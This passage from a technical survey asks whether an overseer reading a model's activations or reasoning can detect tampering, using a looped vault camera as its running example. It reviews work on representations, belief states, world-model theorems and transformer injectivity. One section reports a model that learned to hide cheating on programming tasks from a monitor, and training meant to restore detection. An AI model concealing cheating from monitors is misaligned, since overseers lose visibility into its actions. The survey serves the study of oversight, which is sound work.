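When c = 10, an overseer with no signal loses 0.9 by always halting and 1 by always approving, so halting is better. With the frame representation, the overseer halts after "empty pedestal" and loses nothing. After "diamond", it approves, because approving loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and halting loses 0.9. With the noisy representation, the overseer halts after a flag. Its losses are 0.09 from false alarms and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 from missed robberies, for a total of 0.19. The table repeats this calculation for other values of c.

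| Cost of approving a theft (c) | No signal | Frame representation | Noisy representation | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

At c = 30 the frame representation doesn't help the overseer decide, because approving after "diamond" would carry an expected loss of 1.5, so the overseer halts whatever the reading is. The reading stops affecting the decision once c exceeds 18, the point where 0.05c equals 0.9. The flag in the noisy representation is useful only when c is between 2.25 and 81. Below that range the overseer should approve despite a flag, and above it the overseer should halt even without one. Changing c does not change the activations or their error rates.

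The scale has zero loss in every row. The tamper and frame representations have the same loss as each other for every c, because each merges S with a robbery of probability 0.05. Two representations that Blackwell's order can't rank can therefore be equally good for a given decision. Deficiency, the worst-case measure, is a poor guide to a single decision. At c = 10, it guarantees only that the frame representation's loss is at most 5, which is ten times the actual loss.

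The actions available to the overseer matter as much as the stakes. Suppose the overseer can also send a guard to inspect the vault, which adds a loss of 0.3, and then make the right choice. At c = 10, inspecting after every "diamond" reduces the frame representation's loss to 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, from 0.5 when the overseer could only approve or halt. But the option to inspect also makes the representation much less valuable, because an overseer with no signal can now inspect every time for a loss of 0.3. Reading the activations now reduces the loss by 0.015, compared with 0.4 before.

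The flag can lose its value in the same way. At c = 30, it cuts the loss from 0.9 to 0.39 when the overseer can only approve or halt. If the overseer can also inspect, it should do so after every "diamond", with or without a flag, so the flag no longer reduces the loss.

Merging two cases can also go from harmless to harmful when the overseer gains a new action. If the overseer can halt and replace the camera, this might be the best response to a looped feed but a waste of money after an open robbery, so the scale, which merges the two, would no longer be sufficient. Whether a loss of information matters depends on the stakes and the available actions, so an overseer has to specify both before asking whether a model has kept enough information.

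### Merged groups that share no acceptable action

When there are only two actions, it is enough to check merged states in pairs. If every two of them share a best action, they all do. This stops being true with three actions, as Li and Shen show for a controller that decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist. Suppose three requests produce the same reading, and the loss is 0 for a suitable response and 1 for an unsuitable one:

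| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking suits the first and second requests, assisting suits the first and third, and declining suits the second and third. No response suits all three, but an auditor who checked only pairs would find no conflict, because each pair has a response that suits both requests. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Each request has one unsuitable response, and the probabilities of the three responses sum to 1, so at least one request must get its unsuitable response at least a third of the time.

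Li and Shen prove a limit on how large such hidden conflicts can be. With m actions, any group of states that shares no acceptable choice contains a group of at most m states that also shares none. They allow a choice to be a random mixture of actions, treat each state's acceptable choices as a convex set, and apply Helly's theorem on when convex sets have a point in common. An overseer with three actions therefore needs to check only pairs and triples of states.

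Checking pairs of states that share a representation is enough to tell whether it supports a decision if each state has one best action and the overseer tolerates only losses smaller than half the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action. With more tolerance, every pair can pass even though a larger group fails. Suppose three states each need a different action, and any other action has a loss of 1. For any two of the states, a coin toss between their best actions keeps the expected loss at 0.5, but no random mix of actions keeps it below 2/3 in all three.

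It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Li and Shen constructed a case in which three states share the same reading from Qwen2.5, but the one candidate they found by searching ordinary-language requests did not replicate.

Li and Shen did find that merging increased losses in SmolLM2, another small language model. Their controller received the written policy and two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations using relatively few active features. Two people rated the model's responses, and Li and Shen converted the ratings into losses between 0 and 1. Across 96 situations from policy areas that they had not used to choose the features, the best possible controller with this input had an average loss 0.117 higher than one with full information. With a second autoencoder, the difference was 0.108.

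One pair of requests in this data had the same policy and the same reading. The first asked for an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, and assisting had a loss of 0. The second asked for fabricated documents, and assisting had a loss of 0.8. If both had to get the same response, the best choice was to decline, with an average loss of 0.31. Choosing a response for each request separately reduced the average loss to 0.05.

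Two on/off features have four possible readings, and Li and Shen calculated that three well-chosen labels would be enough for a best response in all 96 situations. The features therefore had enough readings but didn't keep the necessary distinctions. The comparison can't show whether those distinctions were absent from the activations, lost when the autoencoder encoded the activations, or lost when the researchers selected the features.

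### When the loss changes

A developer trains a model on one loss, and an overseer may later use its activations to make a decision with a different loss. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) studies this case with the data held fixed, so any failure comes from the change of loss.

Standard losses have different quotients. Suppose two images have a 55% and a 95% chance of showing a cat. A classifier that only has to name the likelier class can merge them, but a forecaster who has to report the probability must keep them separate. The quotient for squared error separates inputs whose average outcomes differ. The quotient for log loss, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, separates inputs whenever the probability of any outcome differs.

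Sevetlidis ranks one loss above another if it requires every distinction that the other requires, and strictly above if it also requires at least one more. A representation that is minimal for the lower loss fails for a strictly higher one because it merges cases that the higher loss requires it to distinguish. Every probe, however powerful, gives the same answer for those merged cases. For example, naming the vault's state ranks strictly above choosing whether to halt, and no probe on the scale's reading can detect whether the feed is looped.

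Some losses can't be ranked against each other. Predicting the next frame groups S with F, while choosing whether to halt groups L with F. A representation that is minimal for predicting the next frame fails for choosing whether to halt, because it discards the distinction between S and F. A single distinction that the new loss requires and the old one doesn't is enough to cause this failure.

The theorem assumes that the representation is minimal. A model can reach the lowest possible training loss while keeping any amount of extra detail, and the theorem doesn't rule out an overseer reading that detail. The theorem therefore gives overseers reason to worry only if something has pushed the model to discard what it doesn't need.

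Log loss is particularly relevant to an overseer who doesn't yet know the stakes. The overseer should halt when the probability of theft exceeds 1/(1 + c), so any two inputs with different probabilities need different actions for some value of c. To choose the right action whatever c turns out to be, the overseer needs the probability itself.

For log loss, the cost of using a representation has an exact formula. Write X for the input, Y for the outcome and R for the representation. The best forecast from R is the probability of each outcome given R, and its average loss equals the uncertainty about Y that remains, H(Y | R). The same holds for X, so the penalty for having R instead of X is

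H(Y | R) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | R).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the full input would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already has the representation. Sevetlidis notes that the identity is standard. Here it quantifies what a representation has discarded.

In the vault, the frames and log determine the state, so H(Y | X) is zero. "Empty pedestal" also leaves no uncertainty. After "diamond", the best forecast assigns a probability of 18/19 to S and 1/19 to F. The penalty is 0.078 bits when the vault is safe and 4.25 bits when the feed is looped, so the average penalty is 0.90 × 0.078 + 0.05 × 4.25, or about 0.28 bits. The noisy representation's average penalty is about 0.19 bits. The scale's average penalty is 0.1 bits, because one time in ten it reveals a theft but leaves one bit of uncertainty about which kind.

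These numbers don't depend on c. The frame representation discards 0.28 bits whether the merge increases the overseer's loss by 0.1, as at c = 2, or by 0.9, as at c = 30. The scale discards 0.1 bits but doesn't increase the loss for any c. A penalty in bits measures how much worse the overseer's forecasts become, but the effect on a particular decision depends on that decision's own losses.

### Experiments on what representations keep

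Both of Sevetlidis's papers use an artificial data set in which each input has a side and one of five levels. On one side, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the level. On the other side, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The side is enough to tell which outcome is more likely, but estimating its probability accurately also requires the level.

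A representation that keeps only the side has the same accuracy as one that keeps both, 75%, but its best log loss is 0.562 nats, compared with 0.504 for the one that keeps both (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In 300 simulated repetitions the average gap was 0.0584 nats, close to the 0.0585 that the identity gives. The simulation mainly checks the arithmetic, but the example shows that a representation can lose information without any change in accuracy.

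Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy versions of these inputs, either to name the likelier outcome or to predict its probability, and trained probes on the networks' representations. The probes recovered the side almost perfectly from every trained network. They were less accurate at identifying which of the ten combinations of side and level an input had, a task on which knowing only the side gives 20% accuracy. Probes on a classifier with a narrow representation reached 21%, so they recovered almost nothing about the level. Accuracy was 37% for a wider classifier, and for networks trained to predict probabilities it was 48% with a narrow representation and 58% with a wide one. Probes on an untrained wide network reached 32%, more than on the narrow classifier.

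The loss-shift paper tests whether a learned representation also incurs the predicted penalty. Sevetlidis trained a classifier that compressed its input into a single noisy number, froze it, and trained a new forecasting head on that number. The data again had sides and levels, this time with ten levels. The frozen network's log loss was 0.516 nats, compared with 0.499 for a network trained on the full input and 0.562 for an ideal forecaster that knew only the side. Its extra loss was therefore about a quarter of the gap between those two. Retraining the whole network for forecasting brought the loss down to 0.500, so the information was still in the input.

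The evidence from images is weaker. One experiment used dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, with horizontal position as the side and size as the level. Among networks with eight-number representations, those trained with a classification loss had a later forecasting loss of 0.536 nats, compared with 0.524 for those trained on log loss. But only the classification networks had noise added to their representations during training. With 32-number representations and no noise, the losses were 0.533 and 0.524, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, with three training runs each.

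Another experiment used CIFAR-10H, which records the distribution of people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. A forecaster that knew only the majority label would lose 0.095 nats on average, and 0.497 on the most ambiguous tenth of the images. Frozen networks trained on majority labels had a loss of 0.936 when forecasting the full distribution of labels, compared with 0.769 for networks trained on the distribution itself. The networks trained on the distribution also predicted the majority label more accurately (77% against 70%), so part of the gap in loss may come from better training in general.

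The largest real-image test, in Sevetlidis's first paper, uses biological classification. Each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family, so a network that identifies species has to make finer distinctions than one that identifies families. Sevetlidis used photographs of 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife observations. The networks started from ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on other photographs, and had representations of 64 or 512 numbers. Sevetlidis then tested whether linear probes could read the family and the species from each frozen network. The results are averages over five runs.

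| Further training | Size of representation | Family probe accuracy | Species probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 74.6% | 46.2% |
| Family | 64 | 82.3% | 31.5% |
| Family | 512 | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| Genus | 512 | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| Species | 64 | 76.9% | 51.5% |
| Species | 512 | 78.1% | 54.2% |

Training on families made species harder to read, especially in the smaller representation, while training on species made them easier to read. When Sevetlidis shuffled the species labels used to train the probes, accuracy fell below 1%, so the probes were not simply exploiting a flaw in the test.

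However, none of these networks was close to minimal. Someone who knew only an animal's family would name the right species 14% of the time (40 in 277), while a linear probe on the small family-trained network still did so 31.5% of the time. The drop from 46.2% may also be partly due to the limits of linear probes rather than a loss of species information.

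## What training makes a model keep or discard

The wildlife networks that learned to name an animal's family also kept some information about its species, which their objective did not require. A model that does as well as possible on its objective must keep certain distinctions, but it may keep or drop the rest. An overseer can count on any model that is good enough at its task to keep the required distinctions, so it matters whether the objective requires the model to distinguish tampering.

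### Pasts that imply the same future

Most language models first learn by predicting the next token in a sequence. If every possible continuation is as likely after one sequence as after another, a predictor gains nothing by telling the two sequences apart. Researchers in computational mechanics, which studies the limits of prediction, group all such equivalent sequences together and call the group a causal state.

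A past's causal state is a sufficient statistic for the future because it gives the same forecasts as the whole past. It is also minimal, because any other sufficient statistic must separate every pair of pasts that causal states separate. Causal states are therefore the Bayes quotient for log loss when the outcome is the entire future rather than just the next token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which the entire future matters. A source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point.

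| Digits seen so far | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After 0, 1 the observer knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. After 1, 0 the pattern could be at either of two points. Both pasts give the same forecast for the next digit, but they belong to different causal states, and a predictor that merged them would be worse at predicting the digit after that.

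Suppose the vault is robbed at midnight and the model keeps predicting one frame per second. The model receives the log as input but doesn't have to predict it.

If the loop never ends and no other effect of the robbery reaches the camera, the later frames in F look just like those in S. Pasts from the two states then share a causal state, so a perfect predictor of frames can merge them, however far ahead it predicts.

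If the loop runs out at 6 a.m., the camera will show an empty pedestal in F and a diamond in S, so an optimal predictor of the whole night must distinguish the two pasts. A model that merged them would incur the same average penalty as the frame representation, 0.28 bits, but on only one frame out of 21,600. Its average loss per frame would rise by about 0.000013 bits, so a very good predictor might not represent the loop. Christiano and colleagues assume that a strong predictor of the vault will represent tampering. This assumption is most plausible when the tampering often affects something the model has to predict.

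Even an optimal predictor doesn't always have to work out at midnight that the feed is looped. A recurrent network can't look back at its earlier input, so it has to include the distinction in the summary it carries forward. A transformer can keep the raw log in its lower layers and consult it at 6 a.m., so Shai and colleagues treat the requirement as a theorem for recurrent networks and only as a hypothesis for transformers. If the transformer loses access to the log before 6 a.m., it has to carry the distinction forward too. Whether the model has worked out that the feed is looped or only stored the log matters to an overseer who can't follow the log, because the stored log doesn't help them.

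### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep the information needed to predict all future tokens. They generated training data from hidden Markov models. Each of these models has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new hidden state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can estimate how likely each hidden state is and update the estimates after every token. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

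Write the current belief as a row of probabilities, η. Let T be the table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the chance of moving from the first to the second while emitting the token just seen. The next belief is then

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

The researchers trained the transformers on tokens alone, with predicting the next token as the only objective. They then fitted a linear regression from the activations at each position to the belief state an ideal observer would hold there.

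The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers at each position in the final layer, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. It also worked on held-out data when fitted on only a fifth of the inputs. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from just any activations.

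Mess3 can't show whether models keep more information than they need to predict the next token, because its belief states differ in much the same way as their next-token forecasts. The random-random-XOR process is a better test because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token forecast. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The regression recovered the belief states from the activations of all layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

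The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that would matter only later. The final layer only has to predict the next token, so it is a poor place to look for a loop that will run out at 6 a.m.

The failures on single layers don't prove that any layer had merged the belief states. The regression was linear and read one position at a time, while the lowest layer still contained every token across its positions. Combining layers probably helped because attention had brought information from different earlier parts of the sequence to the same position in different layers. The training objective also doesn't require a form that linear regression can read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the XOR process perfectly but doesn't represent its belief states linearly.

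A larger limitation is scale, since these processes had only three to five hidden states. An ideal observer of ordinary text would need to track more probabilities than a model has numbers at each position. A language model must therefore compress its beliefs, and the experiments do not show which distinctions it discards.

### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Later papers examined how transformers form and store these beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) links the geometry to how attention updates beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found a tendency that could affect what a compressed model drops.

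The researchers ran five hidden processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token. A full belief about all five needs 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent given the tokens, five separate two-dimensional beliefs, 10 dimensions in total, contain the same information. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformers' activations, and the result was similar in larger models with room for the full belief. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate beliefs lost information, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy only with further training.

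In the vault, this kind of compression could lose the link between the camera and the diamond. Before any evidence arrives, the chance of a looped feed is 5% and the chance of a missing diamond is 10%. A model that stored these two beliefs separately and treated them as independent would put the chance of a hidden robbery at 0.5% instead of 5%.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied pairs of processes that each take the other's output as input. For one pair, linear regression on a transformer's final layer recovered the beliefs about both processes almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The team then replaced the transformer's belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between its old forecasts and those implied by the new belief. The transformer was therefore using these beliefs, which regression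 alone can't establish. The replacement did not work for every process the researchers tried.

### Planning models that only need to predict reward

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment doesn't need the model to predict everything. Grimm and colleagues introduced value equivalence in 2020 to define what the model must get right. The definition uses a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a set of value functions, which give each situation a number for the future reward it offers. A model is value-equivalent to the environment if, for every policy and value function in these sets, it gives the correct expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next situation. It doesn't have to predict anything else. Larger sets of policies and value functions require the model to get more of these sums right.

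Suppose the vault's controller earns a reward of 1 for every frame that shows a diamond. If the loop never ends, S and F yield the same rewards forever, so a value-equivalent model may merge them. It may also discard a clock visible in the corner of the picture, which a frame predictor would have to keep. If the reward instead depends on a weekly inspection of the pedestal, S and F have different values and the model must separate them.

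*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how little information about the environment maximizing one reward can require. It considers an environment with n states and m actions, starting from complete uncertainty about where each action leads. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are mⁿ such policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, and learning which one is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits.

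With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy reveals about 46 bits of information about the environment, although describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, provided the agent can see which state it is in. The 46 bits cover only what the policy reveals, and a network that follows the policy may store much more.

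### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Several theorems are meant to show that a capable agent must contain a model of its world. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people still dispute whether their paper shows this.

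Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They concluded that the simplest regulator that achieves this always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, and they called this mapping from states to responses a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the response could be the same in every state. For example, a vault controller that let thieves in every night would make the outcome perfectly predictable, so it would count as a model of the vault without containing any information about it.

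The researcher John Wentworth proposed a series of repairs. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes one in which the regulator has only imperfect knowledge of the system. The final version, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), adds an information bottleneck. The regulator receives evidence about the system, stores a summary, and loses access to the evidence. Later it receives a second input, which determines which of many possible games it is playing, and it must act using only that input and the summary.

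The theorem also requires the games to be varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence imply different beliefs about the system, the best action differs in at least one game. An optimal regulator's summary must then distinguish all such beliefs. If the summary also contains nothing unnecessary, it is equivalent to the beliefs themselves, so it is reasonable to call it a model.

This covers tampering only if one of the games depends on it. If the vault's controller may later have to decide whether to call the police, its summary must separate S from F. But if every game rewards only diamonds on camera and the loop never ends, no game requires different actions in S and F, so a summary with nothing unnecessary in it would have to merge them.

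### Agents that adapt and agents with many goals

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies a demand for adaptability instead of a bottleneck. Its agent makes a decision that doesn't itself affect the environment, such as a forecast. The agent has to decide well both in the original environment and after many changes, such as fixing a variable at one value or swapping its values. The result assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, then in almost all environments one can recover from its policies the causal structure and joint probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If it makes small mistakes, the recovered model has small errors and may omit weak causes.

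The theorem doesn't cover variables that have no influence on the agent's utility. For a frame predictor, one such variable might be whether the robber also copied the guard's keys. A looped feed, however, helps determine what the camera shows. To keep predicting frames correctly after someone removes every loop, the agent has to know how often a loop hides an empty pedestal. The theorem therefore covers this kind of tampering, but only if the agent can cope with such a change. A model trained and used only with loops that stay in place might not be able to.

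Richens and colleagues studied agents with many goals in one environment. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n subgoals with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can query the agent can then estimate P with an error of at most

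√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. One requires the action to have the specified result at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other requires more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is aiming for. The value of k at which it switches from one goal to the other gives an estimate of P.

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event of probability 1/2 is at most 0.075. For an event of probability 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet this standard without knowing how often a rare kind of tampering occurs. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model at all. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are.

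Two of the premises rule out the vault problem. The agent can see the full state of its environment, so it would see whether the feed was looped. Its goals also involve every state and action, so every variable is relevant to them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the first premise and also allows agents that act at random, but it still assumes an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals.

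*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to the overseer's problem. It considers an agent that sees only part of its environment, keeps a memory of its history, and bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. When two histories end with the same frame, but one comes from S and the other from F, the correct bets on whether a live picture would show a diamond are opposite. If the agent's memory merges the histories, it has to bet the same way in both, so its chances of betting wrongly in the two cases sum to 1.

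This leads to a lower bound on regret, which is the shortfall in the agent's chance of winning as a fraction of the best possible chance. Suppose a share q of the evaluation consists of merged pairs in which the correct bet for each history wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ. The average regret is then at least 2γq / (1 + 2γ). For example, if the correct bets win at least 90% of the time and the pairs make up 1% of the evaluation, the bound is about 0.0044. An agent with lower average regret can't have merged all of those pairs.

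The bound is zero if no bet distinguishes the histories. Nayebi accepts this limit, noting that no such theorem can show that an agent must separate histories its goals never require it to tell apart. To bet well at even odds, an agent only needs to know which outcome is more likely. Low regret requires knowing the probability itself only if the evaluation offers bets at many different odds. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't know how bad a mistake would be needs to know the probability of theft.

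Except for Nayebi's result about memory, these theorems recover a model from the choices an agent would make across many goals or environments. They show that a capable network has learned how its world works, but not that its activations on a particular night reveal whether the feed is looped.

### Why unneeded distinctions can survive

A model that is free to drop a distinction won't necessarily do so. Sevetlidis names several things that may push a network towards a minimal representation, including a narrow layer, a penalty on complexity and the training algorithm. But good performance alone doesn't guarantee a minimal representation, so Nayebi has to assume minimality to prove that two capable agents have equivalent memories.

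Transformers also tend to retain information because their layers add to vectors, and they almost never give two different prompts exactly the same activations.

Measurements can also make a representation look more compressed than it is. In the experiment with five hidden processes, about 10 dimensions covered 95% of the variance, but a distinction could survive in the other 5%. Rare events contribute little to variance. A flag that is 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a flag that is 1 half of the time. An overseer who examined only the directions with the most variance could therefore miss a sign of tampering that the model had kept.

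Still, if distinguishing S from F doesn't affect the loss, further training could remove the distinction without any visible drop in performance. An overseer whose probe once detected looped feeds would need to test the probe again after each round of training.

### Training models to retain information

Developers can change the objective so that it requires the model to keep more information. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden activations, in order to make those activations a sufficient statistic for all future tokens. This could help with a loop that runs out at 6 a.m., because the model would have to carry the distinction forward from midnight, but it would not help with a loop that never affects anything the model predicts.

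For that case, a developer could train the model to predict more things. If the vault model also had to predict the reading of the scale under the pedestal, S and F would have different futures even with a permanent loop. But the developer would have to know in advance that this distinction mattered and have reliable scale readings for training.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid choosing in advance which distinction a model should keep. They trained models to make their written reasoning as informative as possible about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. They studied the reasoning a model writes before it answers, not its activations, but the problem is similar because training shapes the reasoning to produce good answers and a monitor later uses it for another purpose.

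For each prompt, the method samples several pieces of reasoning, each with an output. It rewards a piece of reasoning if the output sampled with it is more likely after that reasoning than after the other pieces. Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A model could game this reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning, so a second term penalises the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs.

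In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this reduced the average rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

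Another experiment used a smaller model that had learned to hide cheating on programming tasks from a monitor. The monitor initially caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the model was trained with the new method, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed meanings, it caught 54.5%, but the false alarm rate was 20.1%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection to 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement.

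Anwar and colleagues also report that their training helped activation probes predict unsafe behaviour. But the training objective preserves information about the model's output, and the overseer may need to know something else. If the vault model always predicts the next frame correctly from the frames and the log, its output is already certain, and written reasoning can't add information about it. The reward is therefore zero whether or not the reasoning mentions the loop.

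## Information that is present but cannot be read

A standard transformer almost never drops a distinction completely, even when training leaves it free to. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, such a model gives every prompt a different last-token state in the final layer. This makes the layer injective on prompts, so a reader with unlimited computation could work out the prompt from its last-token state. An injective layer therefore ranks equal to the prompt itself in Blackwell's order, and it merges two states of the world only if the prompts already did.

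The theorem seems to rule out the frame representation for the vault. The log differs between a safe vault (S) and a robbery behind a looped feed (F), so the final activations must differ too. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and concerns what a reader with unlimited computation could extract, while a real overseer works with rounded numbers and limited computation.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

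Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and gives one prompt the state θ₁ and another the state θ₂. The two prompts get the same state only if θ₁ = θ₂. If we plot θ₁ against θ₂, the points where this happens form a line. A line has no area, so a starting point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it.

The proof for transformers treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. Each component of the network is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and combining analytic functions gives another one, so the squared distance is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different states is therefore enough to show that they almost never collide.

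For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct a parameter setting that gives them different final states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the construction switches off every layer, so that the final state is just the last token's embedding (its starting vector) plus a vector for its position, and these vectors are chosen so that the two sums differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head puts almost all its weight on the first mismatched token and copies it forward. Each pair therefore has the same final state only on a set of parameters with no volume. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has no volume.

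Training must also not push the parameters into this set. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. The step can flatten a region onto a set with no volume only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it scales small volumes, is zero. This determinant is analytic too, so a single nonzero value is enough to show that it is almost never zero. When all parameters are zero, it equals

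(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d,

where d is the number of entries in a state and w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target distribution. The length of w is less than 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and to the last-token states of every layer. The extension excludes layers that give some pair of prompts the same last-token state whatever the parameters. For example, if attention covers only a limited window of earlier tokens, the last position in a low layer can't depend on the start of a long prompt.

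The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap between two states is large enough to be useful. Suppose the tiny model's loss is ½(θ₁ − θ₂)², which penalises any difference in how it represents the two prompts. Each training step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the gap after 100 steps is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. The model is still injective, but hardly any reader could use the difference.

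### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested six language models for collisions, in which two different prompts produce the same internal state. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts in a set of 100,000 from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, both far above the 0.000001 threshold for counting a collision.

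A further test added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. For Gemma3-1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. In Llama and Mistral, the prompts with the closest states were almost identical pieces of code, typically differing only in blank lines at the end.

Another test, closer to the vault problem, used 10,000 different passages that all ended with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so the next word was always "dog". The last-token states still differed, and the closest pair in Llama's final layer was 6.2 apart. Similarly, a model could predict the same next frame in S and F and still give them different activations.

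These tests show that collisions are rare in ordinary text, even though real models don't meet all the theorem's conditions. The tests cover only a tiny share of possible prompts, so they can't prove that a trained model is injective.

### Where real models depart from the theorem

The proof needs analytic activation functions, which are very smooth versions of the simple nonlinear functions inside a network. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use them. An older function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so different inputs can produce the same representation across a whole region of parameters. The survey didn't cover other sources of discontinuity, such as the routing in Mixtral, which sends each token to only a few of its sub-networks. This routing isn't analytic, so the proof would need an extension to cover it.

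As stated, the theorem requires all starting parameters to be drawn from a continuous distribution, but common software sets some to exactly 0 or 1. A modified proof could probably handle this, since the other parameters are still random. Von Strauss also notes that the guarantee that training preserves injectivity doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both common for large models.

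A model can distinguish two tokens only if their embeddings differ. If the embeddings were identical, swapping the tokens would change nothing in any layer. If the vault's log used two such tokens for "live" and "looped", the model would lose the distinction at the first step. Random initialisation makes identical embeddings practically impossible by chance, but someone could create them on purpose.

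No real model meets the assumption of exact arithmetic. Von Strauss's work covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose states have 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per entry. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. For prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible last-token states, so some prompts must share the same last-token state. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, because ordinary text uses a small fraction of the possible sequences. Reading the states at every position avoids this limit, since each new token adds another 65,536 bits.

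The theorem also covers only prompts made of tokens, so it would apply to the vault's camera frames only if the model first converted them into tokens from a fixed list. Nikolaou and colleagues leave extending it to models that process images or sound as an open problem.

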